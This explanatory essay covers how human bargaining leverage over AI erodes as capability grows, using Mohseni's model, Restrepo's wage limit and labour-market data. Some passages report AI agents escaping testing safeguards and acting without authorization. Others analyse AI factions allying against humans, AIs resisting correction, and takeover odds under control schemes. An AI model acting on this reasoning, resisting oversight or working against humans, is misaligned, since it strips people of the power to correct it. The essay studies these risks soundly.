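# The order and speed at which humans lose bargaining power as AI grows more capable

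## What human bargaining power consists of

Bargaining power, or leverage, is a party's ability to get better terms because the other side would be worse off without its cooperation or could be harmed by its actions. Crane operators have it when nobody else can unload the ships, and a farmer's neighbour has it if he could flood the farmer's field. Economists have had a formal theory of bargaining since John Nash's 1950 paper, and for most of the time since then they have applied it to people, firms and states. More recently, philosophers, economists and legal scholars have applied it to a possible future relationship between humans and AI systems that have their own aims and outperform people at most tasks.

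In this scenario, two or more AI factions compete for resources and influence. An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together for aims of their own, rather than those of humans or another faction. No faction can be sure of beating the others alone, so each would gain from help, and humans are the obvious source. Humans could do thinking work, repair machines, let a faction into buildings, run the chip plants and power stations that every AI system needs, use weapons, and sign contracts that courts enforce. They could also refuse to do these things, or use the same abilities against a faction. A faction could offer humans technical work, protection, a share of what it produces, or information about its rivals' plans.

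Some people think rivalry between AIs would make humans safer. *The polarity problem*, a paper on whether one AI system or several will come to dominate, suggests that humans are less likely to lose their power if there are several. One strategy based on this idea is to play the AIs off against each other, so that each does better by siding with humans than with the other AIs. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this strategy but argues that the AIs would ally against humans instead. Much of the dispute depends on what humans could contribute to an alliance, since AIs have no reason to seek an ally that adds nothing.

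All this is a scenario, and no such rival AI factions exist today. By late 2026, people had observed that AI systems sometimes act beyond their authorization. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes experimental OpenAI models that escaped testing safeguards and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at other organisations. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorized actions by agents running on models from two laboratories. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

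### The disagreement point and the pre-AI baseline

The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if the two reach no agreement. Disagreement might mean a war, a strike, or the two parties going their separate ways. Neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than its disagreement point. In Nash's solution, the parties settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. Ehud Kalai's 1977 version gives each side's gain a weight, and the weights can represent advantages such as patience or speed.

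Suppose two parties can produce 100 units together, but if talks fail, the first gets 20 and the second gets 40. Cooperation then produces 40 extra units. With equal bargaining weights, they split the extra evenly, so the first ends up with 40 and the second with 60. Now suppose the second party becomes able to ruin the first, so that the first gets nothing if talks fail. The extra grows to 60, and the split becomes 30 and 70. The two have not fought, and both still prefer the deal to no deal. But if the first party had 35 units before it met the second, the earlier deal left it better off and the later one left it worse off, which the theory allows.

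For humans the corresponding benchmark is the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off they were before advanced AI. People who expect humans and AI to go on trading to their mutual benefit usually have this benchmark in mind, because they hope to live better than people did before. But a bargain secures only the disagreement point, which can fall below the baseline without violence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities harder to afford even while total output grows. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that AI seems about to replace. A society that let those skills lapse for twenty years and then broke with its AI suppliers would not return to the baseline, because it would have only what remained of its farms, its power stations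 and the people who knew how to run them.

### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a model to test the hope that humans and AI will need each other and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The model treats humans as one party and AI as another, so it leaves out rivalry between factions at first. It assumes that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, but nothing about their inner lives. The two parties don't have to negotiate explicitly, as long as each can affect how the other fares and the division of benefits between them depends on what each would have if cooperation stopped.

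The model starts from one unit of resources, which includes land, energy, materials and anything else both sides can use. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x.

The AI's output from its share of the resources depends on its capability, κ (kappa), which is the amount of goal output it gets from one unit of resources. Goal output is whatever the AI is trying to produce, measured in any suitable units. With all the resources and full human cooperation, the AI would produce κ.

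Without human cooperation, the AI would produce less. Mohseni writes the fraction of output that remains as θ (theta), the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing when humans drop out. Its dependence, 1 − θ, is the share of its output that it would lose without them. In the model, humans must receive some minimum share, enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, the AI's productivity drops at once to the fraction θ. A real drop would be more gradual, and the model uses a single θ for thinking work, physical work, chips and everything else.

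Humans could also inflict a loss on the AI if bargaining failed. The imposed cost, γ (gamma), is that loss as a share of what the AI can produce with all the resources and full cooperation. If the AI could produce 100 units this way and would lose 10 of them in a conflict, γ is 0.1.

The human payoff rises with x, but each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. For calculations, Mohseni uses the formula 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1 by definition, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so a smaller share gives humans the same payoff. Mohseni writes x_h for the share that exactly restores the baseline, which is 1/s with this formula. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, x_h = 0.25, so a quarter of the resources leaves people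 as well off as the whole did before.

Now suppose that the AI has no care for humans at all and gives them resources only when that pays. If it strikes a deal in which humans get the share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it produces κθ on its own and loses κγ to whatever humans do to it, which leaves κ(θ − γ). It prefers the deal when

κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ), which is the same as x < 1 − θ + γ.

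Humans are above their baseline only when x is larger than x_h. Both can be true at once only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

So the two sources of leverage, dependence and imposed cost, must together exceed the share that humans need. Mohseni proves this for cases in which the imposed cost is no larger than what the AI could make alone (γ ≤ θ). Meeting this condition is also enough for such a deal to exist if the minimum share that sustains human work is no larger than x_h, as the figures below assume.

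Suppose an AI can make 100 units with humans and 60 without them, and humans can't impose any cost on it if talks fail. The AI gains from any deal that leaves humans less than 0.4 of the resources. Humans need 0.25 to be as well off as they were, so a deal is possible. If the AI becomes able to make 80 units alone, it will concede no more than 0.2, which is less than humans need. If humans can then destroy 10 units when talks fail, the AI's fallback drops to 70 and it would concede up to 0.3, so a deal is possible again.

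| Independence θ | Imposed cost γ | Limit on the human share, 1 − θ + γ | Is x_h = 0.25 within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | No, exactly at the limit |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 | No, exactly at the limit |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |

With these numbers, exchange alone lets humans keep their baseline as long as θ is below 0.75. If humans can also impose a cost of 0.1, the limit rises to 0.85. Once the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), humans keep their baseline only if they can impose a cost of more than 0.25, which means being able to destroy over a quarter of what the AI can produce.

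Between 0.75 and 0.85, humans are still as well off as before AI, but the AI would do better without them and pays them because they can hurt it. For this reason, Mohseni does not count an arrangement that rests only on humans' ability to impose costs on the AI as a mutualism. Unlike a trading partner, the AI in such an arrangement also has a motive to remove the threat.

### What more capability does to each source

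In the model, a more capable AI does not have less use for people simply because it is more capable. If the AI in the example becomes ten times as capable, it produces 1,000 units with humans and 600 without them, so it still gains from any deal that leaves humans less than 0.4 of the output. Capability multiplies what the AI gets from cooperation and what it gets alone by the same factor, κ, which cancels out of the inequality. A powerful AI that would lose 40 percent of its output without people therefore has as much reason to make a deal with them as a weak AI that would lose the same share. The leverage that comes from dependence shrinks as the AI becomes more independent, and an AI can become more capable without becoming more independent. It might design proteins better than any human laboratory and still need somebody to carry the samples.

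Imposed cost behaves differently because γ is a fraction with κ in its denominator. Suppose the damage humans can do is fixed at 10 units of the AI's output. Then γ is 0.1 against an AI that can make 100 units, 0.05 against one that can make 200, and 0.01 against one that can make 1,000. At an independence of 0.8, the largest share of the resources the AI will concede drops from 0.30 to 0.25 and then to 0.21. Humans who need a quarter of the resources therefore have no margin left once the AI's capability doubles, even though they can do as much damage as before and the AI needs them just as much. To hold γ steady, the damage humans can do would have to grow as fast as the AI's output.

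Productivity in human hands has the opposite effect. If AI makes resources a hundred times as productive for people, x_h falls to 0.01, and exchange alone can keep people at their baseline up to θ = 0.99, provided that the minimum share for sustaining human work shrinks as well. Human leverage must therefore be measured against human needs, and in a rich enough world a small amount of leverage could be enough. Exchange loses all power to protect people only at θ = 1, where humans add nothing and an AI that doesn't care about them would rather have every unit they hold.

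### From a possible deal to an actual one

The condition determines when a good deal exists, and the weight in Kalai's version affects whether the parties reach it. Mohseni calls the AI's weight its bargaining power, p. As p approaches 1, the AI takes everything above the human floor. People then get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the minimum share that keeps them working.

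A calculation with the model's formulas shows how low that can be. If productivity in human hands is 4, humans lose half of their pre-AI payoff when talks fail, and 5 percent of the resources is enough to keep human work going, then the disagreement payoff is about 0.32, against a baseline of 0.63. A human share of roughly a tenth is enough to deliver that payoff. Humans get no more than this even if the AI depends on them for 80 percent of its output.

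Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters. In the version without imposed cost, a deal that would leave both sides above their baselines existed at 62.3 percent of the combinations, but the bargain reached such a deal at only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining weight accounts for the difference. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters and are not forecasts, but they show that the inequality gives the most that exchange can do for humans, and that the actual terms can be much worse. On Mohseni's illustrative path of rising capability, exchange stops protecting humans well before independence reaches the limit.

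### Interchangeable suppliers

The analysis so far has treated humans as a single party, which they are not. Suppose an AI needs some input that several identical groups of people can supply. Each group names the payoff it requires, and the AI deals with whichever group asks for least. As long as the lowest request is above the disagreement payoff, which is what a group would get with no deal, another group can do better by asking for slightly less. Mohseni proves that this undercutting leaves every group with its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the input. If the groups differ only in their disagreement payoffs, the winner gets at most the second-lowest of them. In the numbers used above, a group with a baseline of 0.63 and a disagreement payoff of 0.32 would end up with 0.32, even if the AI could not function for a day without what the group supplies.

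A supplier's bargaining power comes from controlling a chokepoint, which is something the AI needs that only one party, or a united group, can supply. The traditional argument for trade unions is similar. Figures showing that an AI depends heavily on humans can therefore overstate human bargaining power. An AI might badly need human electricians, but if there are millions of them in countries that will not act together, that need gives each electrician little bargaining power.

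Mohseni gives an example where a small elite, 5 percent of the population, controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above its baseline until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. Everyone else needs the AI to care a good deal about them by the time independence reaches 0.5. The gap is this large because Mohseni assumes that ordinary people have less bargaining weight than the elite and lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni gave them the elite's values on both, they needed no care from the AI at 0.5. It still seems right that leverage belongs to those who control what the AI needs, and this matters a great deal in a scenario with several factions. Humans are a chokepoint only if they act together. If one country's engineers can replace another's, each faction can choose between them. Rivalry among the humans then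 lowers what they can get for their cooperation, while rivalry among the AIs raises it, though never above 1 − θ.

### Premises that nobody has proved

The inequality is a theorem, but the decline of human leverage depends on assumptions. Mohseni assumes that as capability grows, independence rises and the imposed cost falls relative to output, and says that neither is a result of the model. Two further assumptions are that a more capable AI has more bargaining weight and that humans lose more from a failed bargain with it.

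There is little doubt about where θ starts. Today's AI systems run on chips that people manufacture, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from grids that people repair, and an AI cut off from all of it would soon produce nothing. Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century about 60 percent of United States output has gone to pay for labour. That share understates the dependence, since an economy without any workers would lose far more than 60 percent of its output. The direction of θ is disputed. Dependence would end with AI that can do all the work humans do and robots that can build and maintain the supply chain for computing. But in work on automation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, new tasks for people can keep appearing as old ones vanish. If that pattern held for advanced AI, θ might rise for a long time and never reach 1. Mohseni grants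 this possibility, and the inequality holds either way.

γ falls if human destructive capacity stays fixed while the AI's output grows. But if that output comes from a few very large, immobile plants, a given strike may destroy more as output grows, and γ could stay level for some time. Whether it does depends on how concentrated the AI's physical base is and how well the AI can defend it, and the model includes neither factor. The inequality also describes a single moment. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so a satisfactory division this year does not guarantee one next year. Mohseni addresses this problem in a separate two-period result.

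Biology and farming provide precedents for what happens when a stronger partner stops needing a weaker one. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion (the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy) after acquiring another pathway that made the mitochondrion dispensable. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell to a small fraction of its former level once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. People bore the animals no ill will but bred fewer of them. Humans, unlike horses and mitochondria, can foresee such a change, organize, and threaten others, so the comparison fits 1 − θ much better than it fits γ.

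### An AI that leaves humans alone

Losing leverage might not harm humans. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues for giving AIs legal freedoms, so that even unaligned ones can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive or resist. Mohseni interprets Barnett as also holding that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything that humans have, humans lose nothing when bargaining fails. Their disagreement point is then the baseline, and it no longer matters whether the inequality holds, because they are as well off as before without a deal. The objection does not affect the claim that exchange cannot sustain a relationship once the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them. But the further claim, that humans then end up worse off than before AI, holds only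 if the AI wants resources that humans use. Even without hostility, an AI that can outbid people for farmland and electricity lowers their disagreement point.

*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page of online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses chimpanzees to argue that an AI would want Earth's resources even with so much available elsewhere. Chimpanzees are endangered although many humans care about them and almost nobody hates them, because humans also want land and wood. People with plenty of space elsewhere still clear chimpanzee habitat, since they can have both. On this argument, an AI would likewise have no need to choose between Earth and the rest of the solar system. The comparison shows that indifference together with an appetite for land is enough to do great harm, but it cannot settle how large an AI's appetite would be.

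An AI might be content with what it has and still regard humans as dangerous, because they could build a rival to it. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about a single superintelligence, and it applies with more force where rival factions already exist, since any of them might recruit the humans. The human capacity to inflict damage, which helps sustain γ, is therefore also a reason for an AI not to leave people alone. Without that capacity, though, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

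### Humans who are cheap to keep, and goals that are cheap to satisfy

A related objection is that even an AI that wants resources could spare humans while giving up almost none of those resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished, considers an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky accepts the figure but argues that it doesn't show the AI would leave the gap. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is 77.18 dollars, and that Arnault does not send strangers that amount on request.

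Mohseni's reply to the objection has the same structure. Growth reduces what an AI gives up by keeping humans, but an AI that does not care about them still needs a reason to give it up. In the model, this reduction matters once the AI cares a little. The weight that the AI puts on the human payoff is α (alpha), which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the AI is fully independent and holds all the bargaining weight, humans reach their baseline only if α exceeds κ/(κ + s/e), where κ is capability, s is productivity in human hands and e is about 2.72. With κ at 100 and s at 4, this threshold is about 0.985. If s rises to 100, the threshold falls to about 0.73, and it stays there if κ and s then grow in step. The required care falls, but in this model it does not become small. The exact values depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so only their movement means much.

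That last result depends on the assumption, in Mohseni's basic model, that every extra unit of resources is worth as much to the AI as the one before. If the AI's goal had strongly diminishing returns, the last billionth of the Sun's output would be worth almost nothing to it, and even very slight care for humans could outweigh that. The inequality also doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is complete with half of the available resources, because it loses nothing by leaving humans a quarter. Mohseni concedes that the claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned assumes insatiable goals, and that this assumption could be false.

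The best case for doubting that premise comes from people who work on controlling AI systems. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* observes that some unintended goals are modest. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task it does, without caring whether the score affects anything else. Developers could grant it that score as long as they never catch it undermining their control. If the arrangement gives the AI 99 percent of its best outcome, and it is 90 percent confident that developers will keep their word, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it rates its chance of success above roughly 89 percent. Developers give up very little and gain leverage, because the AI now has something to lose.

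Redwood Research acknowledges in its post that AIs with easily satisfied goals would still be at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity, since they could then secure the reward for themselves. In Mohseni's terms, the human supply of reward counts toward dependence only while humans are the sole suppliers. If an AI's motives are nine parts modest and one part ambitious, satisfying the modest ones leaves the ambitious one to determine what it does next, though the fear of losing its reward still restrains it. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In the post's test of the method on Claude Opus 4.6, which began by explaining the purpose, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly picked a charity donation in one run and declined both options in the other.

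If Anyone Builds It goes further and doubts that satiable goals would help. People stop wanting oxygen once they have enough, but they keep wanting to improve the world, so their wants taken together have no upper limit. An AI with a hundred modest goals and one open-ended goal would put every spare resource into the open-ended one. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure that the car is red and stays red. This is a strong argument against any claim that an AI's goals will be satiable by default. It is a weaker argument that every AI must behave this way, because wanting a little more certainty has no practical effect if the AI would give up nothing else to get it, and the notes contain no measurement of how much real systems would give up.

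Mohseni extends the model to humans who want the power to correct the AI as well as enough to live on. An AI with a bounded goal can feed everyone with little sacrifice, but correction threatens the goal itself, so the AI has a reason to resist it however few resources it needs. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI must care about humans to accept it. Barnett's point still holds for people who want only consumption. Keeping people content when they also want the power to correct the AI requires it to give up its freedom from interference, and economic growth does not reduce that sacrifice.

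## Thinking work: how its value falls when AI can do it

An AI's independence, θ, will vary across human contributions. It is probably highest for computer work, such as programming, accounting, drafting contracts or analysing experiments. This work requires no physical labour, and once a system can do a job, its developer can start thousands more copies as fast as the supply of chips allows.

People get leverage from thinking work because stopping it would hurt someone. If an AI faction relies on human engineers to find the faults in its software, the engineers can ask for anything up to the loss those faults would cause. Once the faction can find the faults itself, the most they can ask for is the cost of the computing it would use instead, plus whatever it would lose while switching over. The engineers may keep their jobs for years after that, but their leverage falls as soon as the replacement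 works, even if no one has used it yet, because leverage depends on what would happen if they left.

### The last task left to people

The value of human work can rise a lot before it collapses. Suppose a product takes one unit of design and one unit of checking, and extra design can't make up for a missing check. A hundred people can each do one unit of either task per day. Without AI, half of them design and half check, and they make 50 products a day, or half a product per person.

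Now suppose an AI faction has enough computing for 1,000 units of work a day, and its AI learns to design but not to check. All hundred people move to checking, and output doubles to 100 products a day. The designs use only 100 units of computing, and the other 900 go unused because there are too few checkers. One more checker would add a whole product a day, so in a competitive market each person's pay doubles too.

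Once the AI learns to check, people and computing together supply 1,100 units of work, enough for 550 products. Each person now adds only half a product, so pay falls back to its starting level. If everyone stopped working, the faction would still make 500 products.

| Stage | Products a day with people | Products a day without people | Pay per person, in products | Output lost if people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
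| No AI | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AI designs, people check | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| AI can do both | 550 | 500 | 0.5 | 9% |
| AI can do both, with ten times the computing | 5,050 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

The last column shows the dependence, 1 − θ, which stays at 100 percent while AI takes over the first task and drops to 9 percent when AI takes over the second. Pay is a poor guide to dependence. The faction would lose almost nothing if the people in the bottom row left, even though they earn exactly what they earned before AI.

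Real tasks rarely come in fixed proportions. A faction could skip some checks and accept more faults, and its AI would probably learn checking piece by piece, so in practice the drop would happen in more steps. The hundred people would also have to act together, or they would undercut one another as Mohseni's interchangeable suppliers do. The peak is also vulnerable because it gives the faction a reason to direct its research at checking. Learning to design raised output from 50 to 100, while learning to check raises it from 100 to 550.

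### Wages that follow the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo works out where this process ends for a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that some finite amount of computing can replicate any work people do.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the supply of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Hospitality, the arts and judging court cases might be examples. In the model, AI eventually takes over every bottleneck. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its supply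 would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and it would eventually become worthwhile to move some computing to it.

From then on, human labor adds to computing instead of multiplying it. When all work is a bottleneck, output comes to

A × (Q + human labor measured in computing),

where Q is the total amount of computing and A is the output from one unit of it. A person's wage settles at A times the computing needed to replace them at the most computing-hungry work they can do. If replacing an engineer for a day takes 40 units of computing and each unit yields 5 dollars of output, the engineer earns 200 dollars a day however large the economy becomes. Total pay stops growing, output grows with computing, and labor's share of income goes to zero.

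In this limit, labor's share of income and the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working both equal 1 − θ. Today, the share of output that would disappear is much larger than labor's share of income. Restrepo ends the chapter by saying that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that nobody would miss us in the AGI world.

Restrepo roughly estimates how far away that limit is. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, and the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains therefore perform 8,000 to 8 million times as many operations as all the computers. If computing doubled every year, it would catch up in 13 to 23 years. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, so the gap has narrowed since, and nobody knows whether AI needs as many operations as a brain does for the same work. Still,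 the calculation suggests that human labor could remain a sizeable part of the total for some time after AI can do everything, because there would not be enough computing to replace it all.

People can keep supplementary work because they earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost. Restrepo's model economy also includes people with incomes who want to hear live music. An AI faction with no interest in concerts would gain nothing from musicians, so supplementary work could keep many people employed by other people without giving them any leverage over AI.

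Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. The proof requires that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them, and the result no longer holds. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to price people out.

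How suddenly a group of workers loses its wage premium depends on what holds automation back. If the constraint is computing power, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each discovery at once, and pay for a skill drops in one step when the last task it can be used for is automated. In the meantime, workers whose tasks can't yet be automated can earn large premiums.

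### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines take over more tasks. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do steadily more complex ones. Each advance raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

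The tipping point has a simple form. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital and L the amount of labor, both in units that do the same amount of work. Labor earns more than capital only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Labor loses its advantage once machines can do half of all tasks if capital and labor are equal, or ten elevenths (about 91 percent) if there is ten times as much capital as labor. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital, where tasks substitute poorly for each other, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. At that low point, workers earn what they would with no automation, as in the two-task example, so the collapse is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee.

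Investment can postpone the fall without preventing it. Korinek and Suh show that if capital could adjust instantly, wages would rise with every advance in automation short of the last and collapse only when machines could do everything. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks remain:

- In "business as usual" there is an endless supply of harder tasks, and wages rise forever.
- In the two AGI scenarios machines can do everything after 20 years or after 5, and wages collapse as that point approaches.
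- In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once enough capital has built up.

The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the scenarios are not forecasts of timing. In all four scenarios, wages can rise until machines can do most tasks, so rising wages are weak evidence that human bargaining power is safe.

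### What AI can do on paid remote jobs

The *Remote Labor Index*, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how much computer work AI can do unaided by giving it 240 jobs that clients once paid a person to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the material, which includes 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median job took a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if at least two think a reasonable client would accept it.

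The paper that introduced the test, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), found that every AI agent completed less than 3 percent of the projects, with the best at 2.5. Less than a year later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, but notes that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

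Some of the increase came from better conditions. Fable 5 had a limit of 150 dollars of computing per project, up from the original 30, and a second AI agent criticized its work before submission. This hardly matters for measuring leverage, since a faction would also give its AI the best conditions it could.

Checking has not yet been successfully automated in this test, much as in the two-task example. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model in design software to see this, and AI agents are still bad at using such software.

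GDPval, an OpenAI test from the same year, gave a very different impression of the same generation of systems. It compares AI with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites its result that AI matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists an email to a dissatisfied customer as one of the tasks, a much smaller job than a finished advertisement. How much human work AI can replace evidently depends on how finely the work is divided.

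More recent scores on a version of GDPval are relative to other models, so they don't show how close AI has come to matching professionals. Newer models also don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that Astra took about half as many steps per task.

Even if AI scored perfectly on either test, it would still depend on people for some work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients. But the 84 percent failure rate probably overstates how much output an AI faction would lose without people, because most of the failures are in drawings, videos and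 models that a faction may not need, and a failed project might need only an hour of human repair. A faction would care much more about software and AI research, where AI already does a growing share of the work.

### What employment figures leave out

The largest set of employment data on this question comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used it to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by about 6 percent overall.

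Young workers were the exception. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Firms mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more, and base pay barely changed. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

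Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in US survey data for June to August 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. Statistics Canada compared hiring just before ChatGPT with hiring up to August 2026. The hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI could more easily replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

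Together, these studies make a large effect on total employment by mid-2026 unlikely, but the effect on young workers remains uncertain. In either case, they provide little evidence about leverage. A firm may keep staff it could do without because dismissals are expensive, demand is growing, or nobody has yet reorganized the work. Payroll records don't show how much output the firm would lose if those people left. Reduced hiring doesn't necessarily mean workers have less leverage either, since a firm that hires fewer juniors may depend more than ever on the experienced people who check the AI's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. But if firms stop training juniors, there will eventually be fewer experienced workers, and people will have less to fall back on if cooperation with AI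 ends.

Freelance markets are closer to actual bargaining. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 percent. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients were choosing more by price, as one would expect when suppliers become interchangeable.

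PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports a survey in which 45 percent of digital freelancers had more work than a year before and 15 percent had less. Yet clients had asked 28.7 percent to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Those clients still wanted the freelancer and were using AI as their fallback in the negotiation. This is probably the clearest sign so far of bargaining power weakening while employment holds up, though here AI is a tool that human clients use. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects, though both companies have an interest in that result.

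### Comparative advantage and the horses

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a reason to expect that people will still have well-paid work even if AI is better at everything. As Mohseni summarizes the argument, the total amount of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose that in an hour a server can write 100 reports or handle 20 calls, and a person can write one report or handle one call. Each call takes the place of five reports if the server handles it, but only one if the person does. The person still finds work despite being worse at both jobs, because the person and the server's owner both gain if the person takes calls at any price between one and five reports per call.

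In the same example, the person can never earn more than five reports an hour, because above that price, using the server for the calls would give up fewer reports. This is Restrepo's ceiling again, with wages equal to the computing that the person's work saves. If the food, land and energy that keep a person alive cost eight reports for each hour worked, the person starves even though comparative advantage still holds. Smith recognizes this exception. The argument works if AI is scarce because of something people do not need, such as chips, but it fails if the energy that supports people could be turned into more computing. It also assumes that the two sides trade, and a much stronger party might take what it wants instead.

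Even if horses were worse than motor vehicles at every job, they were less bad at some jobs than others, so they still had a comparative advantage. Farmers could have kept all of them working if they had accepted a low enough return. But the land that grew their feed had other uses, and once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, farmers stopped breeding replacements. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by nearly half between about 1915 and 1940, from roughly 26 million to about 14 million, and then by almost four-fifths by 1960, to about 3 million.

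Unlike horses, people can own property, and someone who owns land or shares in AI companies can live well even if their wage falls to zero. Whether they keep that property then depends on law and force, because their work no longer protects it.

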